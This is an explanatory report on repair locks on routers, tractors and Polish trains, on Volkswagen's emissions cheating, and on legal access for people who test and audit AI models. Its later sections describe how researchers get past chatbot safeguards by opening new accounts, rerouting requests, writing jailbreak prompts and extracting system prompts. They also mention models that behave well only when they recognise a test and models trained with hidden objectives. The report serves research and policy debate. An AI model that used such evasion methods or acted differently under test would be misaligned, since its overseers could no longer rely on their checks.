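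The FCC used the settlement to push TP-Link toward a narrower lock. TP-Link promised to investigate how to allow third-party firmware on certain 5 GHz routers while protecting the radio settings. This was weaker than a requirement to allow such firmware, which is how EFF, a digital rights group, reported it. CommLawBlog pointed out that no FCC rule required a router to accept third-party firmware, and its lawyers could not recall another settlement in which the FCC had relied on a general policy in this way.

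TP-Link (2016) acknowledged that its lock was "not a long-term, exclusive solution", but it expected developers of third-party firmware to show that their designs would not give access to the frequency or power controls. That is hard for volunteers, who did not design the router and may not have full documentation for its radio.

Locking the whole router, rather than only its radio, also made it less secure. EFF noted that manufacturers often neglect firmware after selling a router, while many open-source projects release regular updates. An owner who could no longer install open-source firmware such as OpenWrt lost those updates, most of which had nothing to do with the radio.

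### Locking only the radio

A manufacturer can lock the radio separately by keeping the radio's legal limits outside the firmware that owners may replace. It stores the permitted channels and maximum power in protected memory at the factory. When the main firmware sends the radio a request to use a channel, a separate component blocks any request that exceeds the stored limits. The owner can still replace the firewall, the password system or the settings page.

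How hard a lock is to bypass depends on which component enforces it. *Linux wireless regulatory documentation*, part of the kernel's documentation, describes a check in the driver, the software that operates the radio. When somebody changes the country setting, the driver can check who made the change and use data stored on the device to determine what to allow. This prevents accidents, but a determined owner could install firmware with an altered driver that skips the check. OpenWrt's documentation describes a stronger arrangement, in which the radio chip enforces the limits of the country where the router was sold. If an owner takes the router abroad and selects another country, the chip still applies the original limits.

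Linksys used a separate lock for the radio data on its WRT routers, a line popular with people who install their own firmware. Techdirt's *Linksys, Asus Say They'll Still Support Third Party Router Firmware* quotes the company as saying it isolated this data and secured it outside the main firmware. Linksys would not explain the method, which it considered a competitive advantage, so outsiders could not judge how well the lock resisted tampering, or whether it protected radar detection as well as frequency and power.

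Linksys had a commercial reason for the extra work, because its WRT customers wanted open firmware. According to Linux Pro Magazine's *Linksys Says Yes to Open Source Firmware*, Linksys's other routers would block custom firmware. The company apparently found a narrow lock worthwhile only where customers would choose a router because of it.

Separate locks also have drawbacks. Giori pointed out that a phone can use GPS to determine which country's rules apply, but a router cannot determine its location. EFF objected that locking the radio's low-level firmware would leave owners without full control of the device. Owners would still have to wait for the manufacturer or its chip supplier to fix any security flaw in that firmware, but the part they could not fix themselves would be much smaller than if the whole device were locked.

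Software Freedom Conservancy's *First Router Designed Specifically For OpenWrt Released* (2024) announced the OpenWrt One, an $89 router that had passed full FCC compliance tests and lets owners install the software they choose. This undermines the claim that the FCC's rules require a locked router, though passing the tests doesn't prove that owners can't misuse the radio.

The manufacturers' habits have not changed much. *A build system aimed at license compliance* (Edge, 2026) reports a talk in which the Conservancy's Denver Gingerich said that companies that refuse OpenWrt are wrong to blame the FCC. The Conservancy is increasingly concerned that more router makers are locking their devices, an issue separate from the 2026 US rules on foreign-made routers.

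### The emissions shutdown on tractors

Many modern diesel tractors inject diesel exhaust fluid into the exhaust, where a catalyst uses it to break down polluting nitrogen oxides. If the fluid runs out or the system has a fault, the engine's software cuts power in stages. Engineers call this inducement, because it pushes the owner to refill the tank or repair the system.

At the final stage, the engine typically only idles. *Deere & Company's Request for Review and Guidance* (2025), a letter from John Deere to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), explains that some faults clear themselves if the exhaust gets hot enough, but an idling engine may not produce that heat. The tractor then stays "bricked" until somebody resets the inducement, and for years only Deere's dealers could do that.

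The Clean Air Act forbids tampering with emissions controls, and a tool that overrides inducement could be used for tampering. In its letter of 3 June 2025, John Deere told the EPA that existing rules and guidance prohibited manufacturers from letting owners and independent repairers override inducement with generally available tools. It cited a 2010 workshop held by the EPA and California's air regulator, and asked the EPA to allow the override for repairs.

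The EPA agreed on 2 February 2026, announcing that the Clean Air Act was no longer an acceptable reason for manufacturers to withhold repair tools or software (EPA, 2026). Its administrator, Lee Zeldin, accused manufacturers of wrongly using the law to monopolize repairs.

The guidance is more carefully worded than the announcement. The EPA (2026) notes that the relevant text does not restrict who may have a repair tool, so manufacturers can sell one to the public. But they may not provide a general off switch for emissions controls. They must show either that the engine meets the emissions limits with the override active, or that people will use the override only for a repair that restores proper operation. Western Ag Network's *EPA Guidance Allows Farmers, Independent Shops to Repair Equipment Emissions* quotes the further condition that the engine return to its certified configuration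 before going back into service.

The EPA says its guidance on emission system repairs merely clarified the law, while John Deere's *Why EPA Guidance Matters for Farmers and Equipment Owners* calls it a change from earlier guidance. Equipment Dealer Magazine (2026), a trade publication for the dealers who earn money from repairs, argues that manufacturers based their reading of the law on years of signals from regulators. The Association of Equipment Manufacturers' *Equipment Manufacturers Respond to EPA Guidance on Emission System Repairs* (2026) similarly blames longstanding ambiguity.

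Deere's letter supports the manufacturers on this point, since a company that wanted to keep the override from its customers had little reason to ask for permission to release it. But Deere sent the letter five months after the FTC sued it over repair restrictions, so it may have been responding to pressure. And even if the manufacturers read the law correctly, it gave them a reason to withhold the override but not the other functions of a repair program, such as calibrating a new hydraulic valve, which doesn't involve the emissions system.

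Deere said it would offer a temporary override from March 2026 through Operations Center PRO Service, its digital repair tool for customers and independent shops. The EPA has also tried to make the shutdown less severe. In August 2025 it urged manufacturers to revise their software to give operators time to arrange a repair. The EPA (2026) says that, starting with the 2027 model year, new diesel trucks must not lose power suddenly and severely after running out of fluid.

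These changes matter because the override helps with repairs but does not solve every problem. Suppose a tractor's emissions sensor fails during the harvest and the replacement takes a week to arrive. On a strict reading of the guidance, the farmer is not allowed to override the shutdown just to keep harvesting. A gentler shutdown would help during that week.

In July 2026 the EPA applied this thinking to road vehicles, telling manufacturers to give the public the same service and repair information they give their own branded service centers (EPA, 2026).

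### What Deere's settlement requires

The EPA's guidance permits manufacturers to share the override but doesn't require them to sell it at a reasonable price. The proposed Deere settlement that the FTC and five states announced on 8 July 2026 goes further. According to Freshfields' *FTC's John Deere Settlement Signals Scrutiny of Aftermarket Repair Restrictions* (2026), it would require Deere to give farmers and independent repairers the same repair resources as its authorized dealers, including software capabilities, for ten years.

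The order requires "fair and reasonable terms" and lists seven factors for judging them, including the net price that dealers pay, Deere's own costs, what other manufacturers charge, and what farmers and independent shops can afford. If a tool cost dealers $2,000, for example, charging others $20,000 for a licence would be hard to defend. But the order sets no price limit, so the result will depend on how the FTC handles complaints.

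It also covers future tools. Once more than half of Deere's US dealer locations have a new tool, Deere generally has to offer it, or something equivalent, to everyone else. The FTC chose this threshold to exempt tools that Deere is still testing. Deere could in principle avoid sharing a useful tool by limiting it to just under half of its dealer locations, but the other dealers would then lack it too.

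Deere has to report every 60 days while it releases the tools and annually after that. The reports must cover prices, complaints and any alleged retaliation by dealers against people who do their own repairs. According to EFF, Deere was to release some resources immediately and more by the end of 2026.

These details address the failures of Deere's earlier promises. 404 Media's *Farmers Finally Get a John Deere Right to Repair Agreement* reports that Deere had signed voluntary agreements with farm groups, but the tools it then offered were often unavailable, too expensive or worse than the dealers' versions, and the agreements included few ways to enforce them.

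Farmers had brought a separate class action, which Deere agreed to settle for $99 million in April 2026. After legal fees, that would leave about $395 for each of some 200,000 farmers. Deere also promised "fair and reasonable" terms for repair resources, but the settlement defined them poorly. The FTC's order pays farmers nothing, but it gives them better access to tools and leaves them free to sue Deere.

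### Testing the safety arguments

The manufacturers' strongest argument is about pollution. An owner with an override might leave the emissions system off, and a tractor can run for many years. The risk is real because the tool turns the system off for a few hours, and a tamperer would want to keep it off permanently.

But the lock may also cause pollution. According to the EPA, many farmers have chosen older tractors without modern emissions controls because they can repair those themselves. Suppose an old tractor pollutes as much as a new one with its controls disabled. If withholding the override stops 100 owners from disabling their controls but leads 150 others to keep old tractors, the lock increases pollution. The EPA gives no figures for either group, and its announcement was partly political, so it is unclear which effect is larger. Still, a manufacturer that counts only the tampering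 it prevents will overestimate the benefit.

A second argument for locks is that a mistake in repairing the brakes or steering of a heavy machine could kill somebody. That risk may justify restricting certain adjustments to trained people, but not withholding the program that reads fault codes. When the FTC prepared its 2021 report, manufacturers gave it almost no evidence of injuries from independent repair.

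If a hacker could do damage by reprogramming a tractor with a stolen repair tool, keeping the tools from farmers is weak protection, because dealers already have copies and an attacker needs only one. Manufacturers can point out that wider distribution gives thieves more opportunities, but they should design the tractor to stay safe even if a tool is stolen. For example, it could accept only signed firmware and require a physical connection for dangerous changes.

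Locked emissions software can also hide misconduct by the manufacturer, as Volkswagen's did when it cheated on emissions tests. A lock that prevents owners from changing the emissions settings doesn't have to stop outsiders from reading them.

### Trains that stopped after servicing

The Polish case is different because the alleged lock did not start from a government rule. In 2022 an independent workshop, Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS), could not get several Impuls trains running after servicing them. Newag, which built the trains, also competes for maintenance work. SPS hired members of Dragon Sector, a group of security researchers, who copied the software from the trains' onboard computers and analyzed it.

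The researchers reported code that stopped trains under conditions that varied from train to train. iFixit's *Polish Train Maker Is Suing the Hackers Who Exposed Its Anti-Repair Tricks* and Woźniak's *Newag admits* describe three kinds of condition.

| Condition | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| Time standing still | The train locked after 10 days, or 21 days in a later version |
| Location | The software checked by GPS whether the train was near known independent workshops |
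| Date | One train locked from 21 November to 1 December and from 21 December to 1 January |

The conditions sometimes disabled trains that nobody was repairing. According to iFixit, one batch switched off when passing through Mińsk Mazowiecki station, stranding passengers. Two other trains locked while waiting for a place at SPS. Newag had blamed the first failures on bad servicing, but these two showed the same symptoms before SPS had worked on them.

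The dates are also hard to explain as a fault, because an independent workshop had planned to service the train, number 31WE-015, in November 2021, when its first locked period would have begun. Poland's Computer Emergency Response Team considered the researchers' conclusions trustworthy.

The financial motive is plausible. One of the researchers, Michał Kowalczyk, told iFixit that Newag had charged about €25,000 to unlock a train. iFixit puts the market for servicing Impuls trains at around $40 million a year, so winning the maintenance contracts would bring in far more than the unlocking fees.

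### Newag's denial and lawsuits

Newag denies adding any such code. Its spokesman told Woźniak in April 2024 that the source code contained no locking function. The company had earlier suggested that competitors might have tampered with the software, and it repeated a theory that SPS's hackers had damaged the trains.

It then sued SPS and the researchers in two cases. In Warsaw it is claiming 6.45 million złoty (about $1.7 million) for copyright infringement and unfair competition. In Gdańsk it is claiming another 5.1 million złoty for unfair competition and infringement of its personal rights, which in Polish law include a company's reputation.

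One of Newag's explanations is that the Dragon Sector researchers put the locking code on the trains. Newag's copyright claim weakens this explanation, because in it the company says the researchers installed no modified software on the trains. Somebody else might have added the code, but Woźniak points out that Newag has not convincingly explained how it reached trains belonging to several operators.

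Newag made this admission for a legal reason. European law lets the lawful buyer of a program decompile it to correct errors. Newag argues that the researchers only changed a stored value, which corrected no error, so they had no right to decompile the software. Woźniak replies that they could not have known which value to change without studying the program.

The copyright trial opened on 28 August 2024, and at the first hearing the judge rejected Newag's request to hold it in private. Woźniak describes no later court proceedings, and neither Woźniak nor iFixit reports a judgment in either case. By their accounts, no court had decided who wrote the code.

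Newag also says that the researchers endangered passengers by tampering with the control system, but the details of the repair count against this. Dragon Sector changed only settings, which the trains' computers store in a different kind of memory from the program. The researchers left the program alone because a new version would have needed certification before the trains could legally carry passengers. They did so even on 31WE-015, which stayed unfixed because its lock depended on the date rather than a setting.

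Certification is the justified limit in this case, because a workshop should not put untested software in charge of a train's brakes. But certification controls changes to the program, while the reported code reacted to where a train was and how long it had stood there. That trigger is good evidence of the code's purpose. A safety lock should respond to a hazard, such as a failed brake test, and release the train once a qualified person has fixed the problem. There might be a safety reason to inspect any train that has stood still for three weeks, but not to exempt the manufacturer's own workshop. Newag denies writing the code and has not offered a safety reason for it.

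Some operators found a simple way around the GPS condition. Koleje Mazowieckie, which runs trains around Warsaw, disconnected the receiver.

### Choosing between a narrow lock, tools and an override

A narrow lock is the best choice when engineers can separate the dangerous function from the rest of the product. Router owners rarely have a legitimate need to exceed the radio limits, so a manufacturer can lock those settings permanently and leave the other software open. Owners can then make ordinary changes without the vendor's permission, even after the vendor goes out of business. Most of the extra work comes at the design stage, so regulators should ask for separation before manufacturers have built the product. They also need to say what must stay open, because when the FCC told manufacturers what to block, many blocked everything.

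Separation is less useful when a repairer has to work on the protected function itself. A mechanic replacing a tractor's emissions sensor may need to test the system and get the engine to accept the new part. The vendor can provide authorized tools that make approved changes without letting the user write new software. This keeps the certified program intact, which is a strong advantage for both trains and tractors. But repairers then depend on the vendor for the tool and its updates, and the vendor sets the price. Deere's voluntary agreements show that a promise of access may be worth little unless it includes terms on price and equality with dealers, and someone enforces them.

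A temporary override is useful when the protection prevents its own repair, as when a tractor must run at working temperature before its emissions system can recover. It suits harms that build up slowly, since a few hours of extra exhaust from one tractor do little damage. But a train without working brakes can kill people within minutes, and a router that interferes with radar can keep an airport from detecting a storm during the override. The vendor can make restoration more likely by having the override expire after a set number of engine hours and recording each use. An override that the owner can renew indefinitely is effectively an off switch, which the EPA still forbids.

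Tools and overrides help only if the vendor's program is sound. Neither would have helped with 31WE-015, because the reported fault was in the certified program itself. The train's operator needed a corrected version and a way to get it certified without Newag's cooperation.

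## Legal permission to inspect locked systems

A researcher who wants to read a car's software without the carmaker's consent may have to break its encryption. In the United States, section 1201 can make that illegal even if the researcher never shares a copy and reports every fault to the carmaker.

Congress wrote limited, permanent exceptions into section 1201 for encryption research, security testing, reverse engineering, government investigations and some other activities. A researcher whose work fits none of them needs one of the temporary exemptions.

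### How researchers get an exemption

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) explains the procedure. The Office collects petitions, groups them into classes, takes three rounds of written comments and holds hearings. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Office, consults the NTIA, a Commerce Department agency. She then makes a recommendation to the Librarian of Congress, who decides. The 2024 round took about 16 months from the first notice to the final rule.

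Supporters of an exemption have to show that four things are more likely than not:

1. The locked material includes copyrighted works.
2. The planned use does not infringe copyright.
3. Section 1201 causes the difficulty, rather than a contract, a market trend or something else.
4. The difficulty is real and substantial, or will be within three years.

The Copyright Office does not accept hypothetical harm or "mere inconveniences" as grounds for an exemption. Even so, the number of exemptions has grown from two in the first round, in 2000, to more than two dozen recommended by the Register in 2024. They cover repairs to cars, tractors and medical devices, and good-faith security research on computer programs. The security exemption applies if the researcher lawfully acquired the device or has permission from the system's owner or operator.

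An exemption lets a person bypass a lock, but it doesn't let anyone sell a tool for doing so, because the Librarian has no power over the separate ban on such tools. A university laboratory can often build its own tools, but most other people cannot. NTIA's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2024) warns that without outside help an exemption risks becoming "a de facto nullity". An exemption also leaves every other law and contract in force, so a researcher who has one can still be sued for breaking a licence agreement.

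NTIA doubts that the procedure still suits its purpose. A new kind of product can appear just after one round closes, and researchers then wait up to three years for the next. The agency also complains that vendors use access controls for purposes unrelated to copyright, such as resisting research that might reveal flaws in their products.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

In September 2015, the EPA accused Volkswagen of equipping about 482,000 diesel cars sold in the United States with software that recognized emissions tests. In an official test, a car runs on rollers in a laboratory and nobody steers it. The software checked the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and other signs. If they matched a test, it turned the emissions controls fully on. On the road it cut them back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen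 oxides.

Two months earlier, in a July 2015 letter, the EPA had opposed EFF's request for an exemption that would let owners and independent researchers examine and modify vehicle software. The EPA argued that owners might change the software in ways that raised emissions. Carmakers had made the same argument against the exemption.

An exemption from section 1201 would not have made it legal under the Clean Air Act to alter engines for more power, though the EPA's concern was reasonable, since some owners do this. The EPA could reply that a second legal barrier helps because individual owners are hard to catch, but that barrier also stops people who have no wish to pollute. EFF pointed out that some modifications improve emissions or fuel economy, and others have nothing to do with pollution. A signature check alone would have kept owners from running altered code while leaving researchers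 free to read the software.

### Whether copyright law hid the fraud

After the scandal broke, EFF wrote that section 1201 had "shielded" Volkswagen's code from investigation by watchdogs. This is partly right, because an independent researcher who decrypted the code risked a lawsuit, and car companies had used the law to threaten people who got around their locks.

But researchers exposed the fraud without seeing any code, by measuring exhaust, which Section 1201 does not cover. A team at West Virginia University attached portable instruments to the exhausts of three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. In results published in May 2014, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, although both models had passed their laboratory tests. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

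Section 1201 has a permanent exception for government investigations, so the EPA could have examined Volkswagen's software if it had suspected anything. EFF did not name a researcher who suspected Volkswagen but held back for fear of section 1201. Modern cars contain so much code that someone reading it without a particular suspicion could easily have missed a few conditions involving the steering wheel.

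Access to the code might have helped more after the road tests. The tests showed that the cars polluted but not why, and for more than a year Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions. It admitted the deception only after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models without a proper explanation. An independent expert who could legally publish an analysis of the code might have disproved the company's excuses sooner, and the cars would have spent less time polluting.

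Section 1201 made one way of investigating the fraud legally risky, though it did not hide the fraud by itself. The case also shows the value of testing a product from outside under realistic conditions. This worked because anyone could buy a Volkswagen and drive it, and the company could not take the car back if it disliked the results.

### The 2015 exemption

In October 2015, the Librarian of Congress granted an exemption for inspecting and modifying the software in cars, tractors, and other vehicles. It took effect a year later, which gave regulators such as the EPA time to prepare. EFF called the delay unjustified, given the Volkswagen scandal and a long series of security flaws in cars.

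In its letter, the EPA had treated studying the emissions software and disabling the controls together, but the exemption separated them. The agency's 2026 guidance on tractor repairs makes a similar distinction.

### The 2024 petition on AI research

The next big test of the procedure came in 2023, when Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption to study bias in generative AI models, which their users do not own. Three organizations supported the petition: HackerOne, which runs programs that reward people for reporting flaws; the Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for legal protection for security researchers; and OpenPolicy. They and a group of academics wanted the exemption to also cover research on other harmful outputs, such as sexual imagery and copyright infringement. The existing security exemption might not protect such work, because a model that discriminates against some job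 applicants is faulty but not necessarily insecure.

The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to the Office to stress the value of this research. A trade association for app developers, the bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs, and a coalition of copyright owners opposed the exemption. The licensing bodies feared that it would cover any disc player or television with AI in it. No leading AI developer filed an objection in its own name.

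The supporters described three barriers. AI companies require accounts, which they can suspend. The companies also limit how many requests a user can send in a given time, and they use training and filters to make their models refuse certain requests. Researchers get past these barriers by opening new accounts, spacing out or rerouting their requests, and writing jailbreak prompts.

The Register narrowed the proposal to generative AI that companies offer as an online service, because nearly all the evidence concerned such services. She accepted that the research was valuable and probably did not infringe copyright. The petition failed on the third requirement, causation. In her view, researchers had trouble because companies controlled their own platforms, and they would have the same trouble without section 1201.

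| Barrier | How researchers get past it | Why the Register thought section 1201 did not apply |
|---|---|---|
| Account suspension | Open another account | The new login is valid, and most district courts have held that using a valid login is not circumvention |
| Limits on requests | Wait between requests, or change internet address | The limit asks users to hold back, and does not demand a password or process to gain access |
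| Refusals and filters | Write a jailbreak prompt | The model processes it like any other prompt, and countless ordinary prompts get through |

The reasoning about request limits is easy to follow. OpenAI's documentation explained how to wait and try again after reaching a limit, so a researcher who did this was following the rules. The reasoning about jailbreaks is more open to dispute, because a jailbreak defeats the purpose of a safeguard and section 1201 forbids people to "avoid" or "bypass" an access control. The Register answered that the safeguard never controlled access, since anyone with an account can already use the model and the safeguard only affects some of its answers.

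NTIA supported the exemption, though it agreed with the Register about accounts and request limits. They disagreed about jailbreaks that extract a system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer often adds to a user's request and trains the model not to reveal. NTIA thought a researcher who used such a jailbreak would be circumventing an access control. The Register did not think the evidence supported this.

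### The evidence of harm to research

The petition's supporters also had to show that section 1201 discouraged research, and the record contained two specific cases. In one, researchers testing jailbreak prompts on several chatbots left Ernie, from the Chinese company Baidu, out of the main study, partly because Baidu suspended accounts after repeated attempts. They tested OpenAI, Microsoft and Google chatbots without reporting any trouble.

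The other case involved Midjourney, an image generator. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Reid Southen, a film artist, tested whether it would reproduce images that belonged to other people. After Southen reported his first results, Midjourney banned him. It also changed its terms to forbid customers from using the service to "try to violate" intellectual property rights, with legal action as a possible penalty. Southen opened two more accounts to finish the project. Midjourney banned those too and kept the subscription fees.

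A rule against trying to violate copyright also forbids testing whether an image generator copies film stills, because the test requires asking it for something similar. However, the Register of Copyrights saw no sign that Midjourney had relied on section 1201, and Southen completed the work. An exemption from section 1201 would not have restored his accounts or returned his money.

Supporters also said that fear of section 1201 had a general chilling effect. NTIA found the researchers' statements convincing. The Register did not, because nobody had identified a specific project that a researcher had abandoned for this reason. Her standard is hard to meet, since a researcher who drops an idea on a lawyer's advice rarely says so publicly. But the supporters were asking for relief from section 1201, and their evidence mostly concerned account suspensions. Several of the academics acknowledged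 in a paper that legal protection would not stop companies from closing accounts.

The Register also worried about an exemption that people would use mainly on other people's servers. Earlier exemptions were written for researchers who had lawfully obtained the device or the work. A tester on a company's server uses computing power that the company pays for, and heavy unauthorized use might make free or cheap services harder to offer. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024) records that the Librarian adopted all the Register's recommendations.

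### A refusal that helped researchers

The Hacking Policy Council had wanted an exemption, but it had also asked the Copyright Office to say plainly whether common research methods broke the law. NTIA had made a similar request. In an analysis for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, Harley Geiger, who had represented the council at the hearings, and Tanvi Chopra called the result good news for people who test AI systems. The Office's reasoning would now weigh against a company that threatened a researcher under section 1201 merely for using a jailbreak prompt or opening a new account.

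In one respect, the refusal was better for researchers than a narrow exemption. If the Office had exempted only academics who study bias, a company could have argued that anyone else who wrote a jailbreak prompt was breaking the law. The Register gave this risk as a reason for refusing, and her reasoning helps journalists and hobbyists as much as professors.

The protection is weaker than an exemption in other ways. The Register based her conclusions on the evidence before her, and a court could disagree, as NTIA did about system prompts. Her analysis also does not cover other anti-hacking laws. Geiger and Chopra single out the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against breaking into computers. The Justice Department has a policy of not charging good-faith security researchers under that act, but the policy may not cover research on bias or false answers. In late 2024 the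 department was considering how to protect people who report flaws in AI systems.

Encryption remains the largest gap. Suppose an employer's laptop runs an encrypted AI model that ranks job applicants, and a researcher who owns a copy wants to know whether it marks down older people. Testing the model with invented applications should be legal. Decrypting it to see how it reaches its scores probably violates section 1201, because the researcher is studying discrimination, not security. The security exemption would let the same researcher decrypt the same model to look for ways hackers might take it over. The Register refused to extend that exemption to bias research, partly because nobody had formally asked her to.

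The rules that matter most for such research therefore depend on where the model is. If it runs on the developer's server, the developer's terms matter a great deal and section 1201 is unlikely to matter much. If it is encrypted on a device, section 1201 may decide whether the work is legal. If the developer has released the weights, neither is likely to be much of an obstacle. The academics told the Office that independent testing had concentrated on Meta's open models because nobody could close a researcher's account for testing a downloaded copy.

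### The next round of exemptions

The next exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) announces that the Register intends to renew all but one of the current exemptions without further contest. The exception is medical device repair, which drew serious opposition and must go through the full procedure again. The exemption for security research will therefore probably be renewed.

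Petitions were due on 24 August 2026, and the Office has grouped the new requests, together with the disputed one, into ten classes. In its summary, the Office identifies Class 8 as software repair but does not say whether any of the others concerns AI research. Supporters of each class have until 7 December 2026 to submit evidence. Opponents can respond until 22 February 2027, and replies are due a month later.

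A new AI petition would do better if it focused on encrypted models in devices, where section 1201 is clearly what hinders research. The 2024 petitioners gave no examples of such models. A new petition would need to name the device, the lock and the research that the lock prevents. A second petition about online chatbots would probably fail for the same reason as the first, and Congress or the AI companies would have to solve that problem instead.

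### What a safe harbor would promise

A safe harbor is a promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test a system in good faith. Longpre and colleagues (2024) made the best-known proposal for one in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, and some of them also backed the petition. Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" compares the policies of seven developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Cohere, Inflection and Midjourney. The first four promised some legal protection to people who reported ordinary security flaws, but these promises generally didn't cover research on harmful answers. OpenAI and Cohere were partial exceptions. OpenAI had extended its promise to academic research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the paper's proposal. Cohere allowed deliberate attacks on its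 models if the tester reported the results responsibly, though it made no explicit legal promise.

Under the proposal, a company would make two promises. The first, a legal safe harbor, is not to sue researchers who follow reasonable rules for reporting flaws. The second, a technical safe harbor, is not to suspend their accounts. The second promise matters more in practice. Southen lost four accounts and several subscription fees, but the record before the Copyright Office does not show that Midjourney sued him. Longpre and colleagues put the cost of repeated suspensions at hundreds of dollars, a figure the Register thought poorly supported. A funded laboratory could easily pay that much, but a student might not be able to.

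These findings describe policies in early 2024, and a company can change its terms at any time. Before starting, a researcher needs to check whether the current promise covers harmful answers as well as security flaws, whether it protects the researcher's account as well as the researcher, and who decides what counts as good faith. In 2024, Anthropic and Meta alone decided what counted as good faith under their policies, so a researcher whose findings might embarrass either company had little reason to rely on its promise.

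### Why developers restrict testing

Developers have reasons to restrict testing besides hiding faults. A researcher who asks for bomb-making instructions in fifty different ways looks just like a criminal doing the same. Suspending accounts after repeated attempts slows criminals down, but a company cannot exempt everyone who claims to be a researcher, because criminals will make the same claim.

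Longpre and colleagues suggest letting someone other than the company decide who qualifies. A university or a public research body could vouch for researchers in advance, and an independent reviewer could hear appeals from people whose accounts a company had closed. A criminal would find it harder to get a university's approval than to tick a box. But advance approval favors people at well-known institutions. Southen, an artist working outside a university, might not have qualified. Appeals would suit someone like him better, if the reviewer acted quickly.

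Companies may also fear that published jailbreaks will teach others to misuse their models. Researchers can limit this risk. Some studies in the Copyright Office's record added warnings, printed only a few examples, or shortened the harmful answers. A safe harbor could require such precautions, along with advance notice to the company so that it can fix the fault before publication. It should also set a deadline, because a company could otherwise block publication by never finishing the fix.

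The expense of answering test questions is a weaker reason to restrict testing. Many researchers pay for their accounts, and a company can cap how much each of them uses. Developers have more reason to worry about copying of their models, since copiers have already exploited research programs. But a test of safeguards usually needs thousands of questions, far fewer than the copying campaigns that Anthropic reported used. A cap could therefore allow most testing and still be too low for copying on that scale, as long as the company also checked that no one was using hundreds of accounts.

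A ban on all jailbreaking is broader than necessary. A narrower rule would exempt identified researchers who stay within a cap, report what they find and handle dangerous answers carefully. The company could still suspend anyone else who jailbreaks its model. Companies already allow something similar when they invite outside evaluators to test a model before release, but they choose who takes part.

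Even a generous safe harbor would not give outsiders everything they need. The academics told the Copyright Office that companies sometimes changed a model mid-study without notice, so later results could not be compared with earlier ones. They also said that some companies had stopped showing the scores a model gives to each possible next word, which researchers had used to measure its behavior more precisely, and that others did not reveal which model was answering. A promise not to sue or suspend anyone would fix none of these problems, because they depend on what the company chooses to show.

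## Auditors' access to closed AI models

An auditor of a closed AI model can examine only what the company agrees to show. This may be just the model's answers, or also the calculations inside the model and the company's records. Auditors have the company's permission, so they don't need the exemptions and safe harbors that uninvited researchers need, and their main constraint is the agreement they sign.

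### What each level of access shows and exposes

With black-box access, an auditor can only send requests and read the answers. This is enough to count how often a model refuses dangerous requests, or to check whether it scores men and women differently for the same job. It is much less useful for finding out why the model behaves as it does. A model that behaves well only because it recognizes a test gives the same answers during that test as one that always behaves well.

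Even with black-box access through ordinary interfaces, researchers have worked out a model's characteristics, extracted some of its training data or distilled it, according to earlier studies cited in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026).

Grey-box access adds some intermediate information, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. If a model answers "no" with a probability of 0.51, a small change in the question might produce a "yes", while a probability of 0.99 suggests a firmer answer. The same probabilities also help anyone trying to copy the model, because a student model trained to imitate it learns more from them than from the chosen word alone.

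White-box access lets auditors examine a model's internals. A language model turns text into numbers and passes them through a series of layers that transform them. Auditors can, for example, look in these layers for patterns that tend to accompany lying. With access to the weights, they can also fine-tune the model to see whether it has abilities it doesn't normally show. The company can let auditors run these experiments on its own machines without giving them a copy of the weights.

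Goyal and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. A team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, but a team limited to the ordinary interface did not. Goyal and colleagues also cite a study that found only a weak advantage for lie detectors that used a model's internals, so the benefit of deeper access seems to vary with the task.

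Auditors need documents and logs to answer questions about the company rather than the model, such as whether staff ran the tests they said they would and what they did when a monitor raised an alarm. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. It received the unredacted report, sample data from earlier tests, and a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team. The critique let METR check whether the report had dealt with objections from Anthropic's own staff. But such records may also reveal training methods, business plans, customers' conversations and unfixed security flaws.

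| Access | What an auditor can check | What the company exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Refusals, errors, unequal treatment | Text for distillation, perhaps some training data |
| Word probabilities | How firmly the model holds an answer | Better material for copying |
| Hidden layers | Internal signs of lying or manipulation | Details of the model's design |
| Weights | Hidden abilities, effects of fine-tuning | The whole model, if a copy leaks |
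| Documents and logs | Causes of failures, company conduct | Methods, plans, private data |

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise earlier, while a company is using a model internally. Apollo, which tests models for deception, wants "embedded" evaluators who work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee. Apollo does this kind of work itself and stands to benefit, but the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 supports its argument. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* identifies the main model involved as a research prototype that the company never intended to release, so a test of OpenAI's finished products would have missed it.

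### Comparing access, data and compute

Companies and auditors mostly argue about how much of the model an auditor may see. Goyal and colleagues also considered access to data and computing power, and measured how much each improved an audit.

The researchers simulated the auditor with a probe, a small neural network that receives information from the audited model and gives a verdict. Access was the number of layers the probe could see, starting with the model's answer and working back toward the input. Data was the number of queries the auditor could make. Compute was the probe's size, measured by its number of adjustable parameters. The researchers tried many combinations of the three and ran each 64 times, with different random starting points and data.

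This design can show whether one resource substitutes for another. If a probe with many queries and no internal access does as well as one with few queries and full access, an auditor could accept more queries in place of the access the company refuses.

The researchers chose three audit tasks.

| Task | Models audited | Queries | Probe size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
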